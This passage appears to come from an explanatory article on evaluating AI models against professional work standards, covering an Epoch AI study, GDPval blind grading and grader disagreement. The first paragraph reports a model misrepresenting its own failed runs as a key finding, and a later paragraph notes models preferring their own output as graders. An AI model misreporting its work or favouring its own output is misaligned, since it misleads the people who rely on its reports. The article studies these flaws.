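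They regard 65% of the work as failures because a manager would have rejected or returned it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark of multiple-choice questions about experimental design might well have missed this, because the model had to notice its own mistake without being prompted.

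The choice of tasks also affects this average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If the tasks count equally, a perfect score on that task would have raised the leaders' average by about 3 points. The effect is small so far, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay low while models take over more of the work.

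*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up covering newer models, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% for the quality of its work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether they matched "a professional" on that task depends on whether the professional is a contractor or an employee.

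These results show that the models fell short of a standard written for employees, but not necessarily that they did worse than employees would. A new employee's first draft would probably miss some of the criteria too. For a direct comparison, graders would need to mark people's first attempts alongside the models' without knowing which is which.

GDPval, a test of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, used blind grading of this kind. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, grading took about an hour per question, and human experts beat the models of that time by a small margin. The models lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, less because of factual errors. A client might care about those faults as much as the graders did, but the result is weak evidence that the experts knew more than the models.

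Expert graders also disagree. For GDPval, two graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time, according to the economics newsletter Justified Posteriors. If one piece was better each time and graders made mistakes independently, each grader picked the better one about 82% of the time. These mistakes pull the result towards a tie. If the human's work were better on 65% of tasks, graders would prefer it on only about 60%. The true difference may therefore be larger than a close result suggests, and having several graders judge each task would help to reveal it.

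An average preference can also hide rare but serious errors. Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the models' losses in GDPval came from catastrophic errors, such as recommending fraud. A firm might reject a model because of such errors even if graders preferred its work most of the time.

Using AI models as graders would be much cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That bias would invalidate a claim that models exceed experts, so people probably have to do the grading for now. At an hour per piece, grading 300 pieces of work would take about as long as testing 59 toxicologists on 30 questions each. Epoch AI kept the grading manageable by using only 11 tasks, all from its own work. Its results are therefore a good guide to work at Epoch AI, but a law firm or a poison centre would learn more from grading a few dozen of its own tasks.
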